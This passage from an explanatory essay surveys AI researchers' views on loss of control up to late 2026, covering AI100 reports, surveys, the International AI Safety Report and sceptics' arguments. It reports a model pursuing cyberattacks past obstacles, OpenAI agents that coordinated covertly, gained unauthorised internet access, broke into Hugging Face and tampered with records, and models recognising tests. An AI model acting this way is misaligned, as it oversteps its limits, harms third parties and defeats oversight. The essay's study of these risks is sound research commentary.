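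But Mythos 5 is highly capable, and capability can make this danger worse. When it did not complete an attack in the wider test, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas the reasoning of several other models was mainly about harm or the limits of the exercise. A more capable model with the same disposition would get past more of those obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attempts to deliver malicious code rose from none with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 7% of runs with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

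## How do AI researchers regard the question in 2026?

AI researchers take loss of control much more seriously at the end of 2026 than Dietterich and Horvitz did in 2015. Some of the best-known think it could happen within years, and Horvitz has helped write a warning about it. But researchers disagree about how likely it is, and surveys have not settled the matter because their questions and respondents differ.

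### Three reports from AI100

AI100, the successor to the AAAI panel, offers a rough record of how established academics have seen the subject. By its own account, the panel's questions proved too large to settle in one study, so Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a new group of researchers to assess the state of AI and its effects on people's lives.

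Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first group, which reported in 2016. Its members found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They explained that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to soon. Their finding is close to what Dietterich and Horvitz had written a year earlier, and it leaves open what would happen once such machines existed.

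Michael Littman, who had used computational complexity to argue against runaway intelligence, chaired the 2021 panel. The panel's chapter on the most pressing dangers covers misplaced faith in technical solutions, statistical judgements in the justice system, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. It does not cover machines escaping human control.

The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its 12-person panel, which included Peter Norvig and Toby Walsh. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's 12 main conclusions. The tenth begins, "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". By contrast, Dietterich and Horvitz's January 2015 essay placed doomsday scenarios nearer to science fiction than to fact.

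In its tenth conclusion, the panel did not specify which risks it had in mind, and it gave equal weight to existing ethical concerns in the second half. Some of the science fiction may be about warfare, since the panel also wrote that AI in warfare had gone from speculation to a "transformative force in active conflicts". The panel came closer to discussing loss of control in its conclusion on cybersecurity, where it distinguished people's abuse of AI from the possibility that powerful systems "might cause real-world harms".

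Wooldridge's panel also wrote that, even five years earlier, few people had foreseen where AI would be. Its members told readers, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

### What the surveys measured

A dozen panelists chosen by a committee cannot represent a whole field, and people have tried to poll it since at least 2009. The poll closest to Dietterich and Horvitz's own circle dates from 2016. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked AAAI's fellows, senior researchers honoured by the association, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Of the 193 fellows, 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never". Etzioni concluded in MIT Technology Review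 that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that this did not follow, because Etzioni had asked about timing, not danger, and someone can worry a great deal about an event more than 25 years away. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll. The poll is still useful for reading the 2015 article because it suggests that, to most senior researchers at the time, "far in the future" meant after 2041.

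In October 2023, researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and included questions about the dangers of AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines early the following January focused on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and argues that the survey may have been biased towards alarm.

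The 5% was a median, and the question covered human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another set of respondents answered a narrower question, about the same outcomes happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so many respondents probably did not have a settled estimate and were reacting to the wording. The figures show that a typical respondent was unwilling to treat the risk as negligible, but they are much weaker evidence of how large it is.

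The 2023 survey also asked researchers how fast they wanted AI to progress. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that roughly a third wanted slower progress, a similar share wanted faster progress, and 27% thought the current pace was right. Those who wanted it "much faster" outnumbered those who wanted it "much slower" by three to one.

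In 2025, AAAI published a survey with 475 respondents. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and 70% opposed halting research towards it until people could fully control such systems. That April, Tech Brew (2025) reported on another survey of AI researchers, in which four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it.

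By November 2026 the balance of opinion seemed to have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable models. This figure covers only those models and combines people who would slow down with people who would stop, so it is not directly comparable with the one third who favoured a slower pace for AI in general in 2023. Researchers might also want a slower pace because of jobs, cyberattacks or the concentration of power, without expecting humans to lose control of AI.

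Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons, but their samples are much smaller. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when this might happen and how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

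That split has two plausible causes. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, so they may know more. They also work among people who have staked money and careers on rapid progress, which could make them too ready to expect it. Twenty-five interviews cannot show which cause matters more.

Many researchers at AI companies have since expressed this concern publicly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.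 Because people chose whether to sign, the number of signatures is weak evidence of what share of employees agree. It does show that the worry no longer comes "mostly from outside of computer science", as Dietterich and Horvitz said it did in 2015.

The safety researcher Paul Christiano has become more alarmed. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but in September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, was among those who backed the warning.

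### Horvitz and Dietterich since 2015

In June 2026, Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West published an editorial in *Science* about people's shrinking understanding of AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap*, reports their argument that the window for understanding AI is narrowing, and that AI may soon understand people far better than people understand it. They are concerned partly because AI systems are helping to design other AI systems. They wrote that people may come to depend on systems they do not understand unless they work to keep AI intelligible.

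People could keep every formal power to correct or stop a system and still lose control because they lack the knowledge to use that power well. This could happen without a rebellion or a sudden leap in intelligence. Dietterich and Horvitz described the same problem in 2015 for pilots who take over from an autopilot, and the editorial extends it to society as a whole.

Three months later Horvitz went further in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). His 21 co-authors include Hinton, Pachocki, Yoshua Bengio and Sheila McIlraith, who chairs AI100's standing committee. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and concludes that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible.

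Dietterich and Horvitz cited complexity as a reason for doubt in 2015. The 2026 work treats the same difficulty as something to measure, using r, the returns to research effort. This quantity corresponds to λ/β in the growth model described earlier, so progress speeds up only while r is above 1.

The estimates they cite, from three subfields of AI research, put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster than today's within about 18 months.

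These conditions are demanding, and Chan and colleagues spend much of the paper on them. If the computing needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an explosion. Training data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more however skilled the researchers are. Chan and colleagues also say that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that level.

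Their argument about control, which is less mathematical, is that as people do less of the research, they lose opportunities to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then corrupt the development of its successors or get past the measures meant to contain it. The authors describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, working on cybersecurity tests that should have kept them apart, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. The authors write that more capable systems might keep running beyond their operators' reach, and that the worst outcomes include human extinction.

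In 2015, Horvitz was confident that people would be "very proactive" about how they used AI. In a 2026 paper, he and his co-authors wrote, "Relative to the stakes, we are not sufficiently prepared." Dietterich and Horvitz had asked computer scientists for scholarly work, whereas Horvitz and his 2026 co-authors ask governments to consider mandatory reporting by AI companies, outside evaluation of systems before the companies use them internally, and ways to pause particular research workloads.

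Horvitz signed a paper that calls preparation urgent, so he can hardly think the subject remote. He may still think the worst outcomes unlikely, and a paper with 22 authors does not show what probability any one of them puts on disaster.

Dietterich's later position is harder to determine. He contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by Bengio that treats loss of control as one of the risks of general-purpose AI. His contribution is evidence that he takes the subject seriously, but it does not show that he has changed his mind about how likely loss of control is, because contributors to a long collective assessment need not endorse every judgement in it.

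### A subject with its own definitions

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing the field has to a common reference work. It draws on contributions from 100 experts and runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. It covers deepfakes, job losses, biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control, which it describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report, published in February, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warned that safety testing was getting harder because models increasingly recognise when someone is studying them.

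Researchers have also made loss of control a regular part of their agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) has a section on assessing this risk, alongside sections on evaluating systems and predicting their effects on society. Another section covers verification, which even the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 wanted researchers to study.

The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* is much narrower than the one implied in 2015, when Dietterich and Horvitz asked for research on "even temporary losses of control". In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposed a scale that covers both definitions and grades events by severity and duration. "Deviation" is the mildest grade, "bounded" loss of control is more serious but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control is permanent.

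Researchers who say that loss of control is already happening and those who call it speculative may be talking about different grades on Apollo's scale. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Those would sit near the bottom of the scale, and their number is weak evidence about the chance of an event at the top. How much they bear on that chance depends on whether more capable systems would make the same kind of failure harder to reverse.

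Apollo also suggested limiting what an AI system can do by controlling where people deploy it and which tools and permissions they give it. Dietterich and Horvitz's warning about giving autonomous systems access to dangerous resources is based on the same idea.

Theory has advanced less than institutions have. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer, a computer scientist who applies game theory to AI, writes that the idea of AI systems designing ever better successors was abstract and futuristic "until recently", but that AI's current abilities in programming, mathematics and research make it plausible. Conitzer also argues that people still lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Dietterich and Horvitz noted a similar gap in 2015.

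### The case that the risk is remote

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made perhaps the best case for doubt in a 2025 essay that treats AI as a "normal technology". They accept that AI may prove as important as electricity, but expect it to change the world over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that even a capable AI system gets power only if people give it access to things that matter. People can withhold that access, monitor the system, restrict its permissions and install ways to shut it down, all methods that engineers already use in other fields.

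Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem. They argue that a system that takes instructions too literally would fail at many small tasks before anyone trusted it with a large one, so its makers would either fix it or abandon it.

Sceptics can also draw on more recent work. Wooldridge's panel concluded that scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power, is reaching the limits of both, and that the field is shifting towards models that spend longer reasoning. Chan and colleagues concede that AI might become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. They add that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

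This case is weakest when applied to AI companies themselves. Slow adoption protects hospitals and power stations, but an AI company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, without waiting for cautious customers, and outsiders may not know. The argument about small failures also assumes that a system will behave later as it does in tests, which is a less safe assumption when models can recognise a test. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that access matters, and the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 support them up to a point, because several ordinary precautions were missing or inadequate.

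Other critics object that talk of losing control distracts from harms people already suffer. Attention is limited, and Dietterich and Horvitz had put bugs and cyberattacks first. The objection is strongest against research that would be useful only if superintelligence arrived. It is much weaker against incident reporting, independent testing and isolated test environments, which Chan and colleagues recommend and which would also help against ordinary software failures or human attackers.
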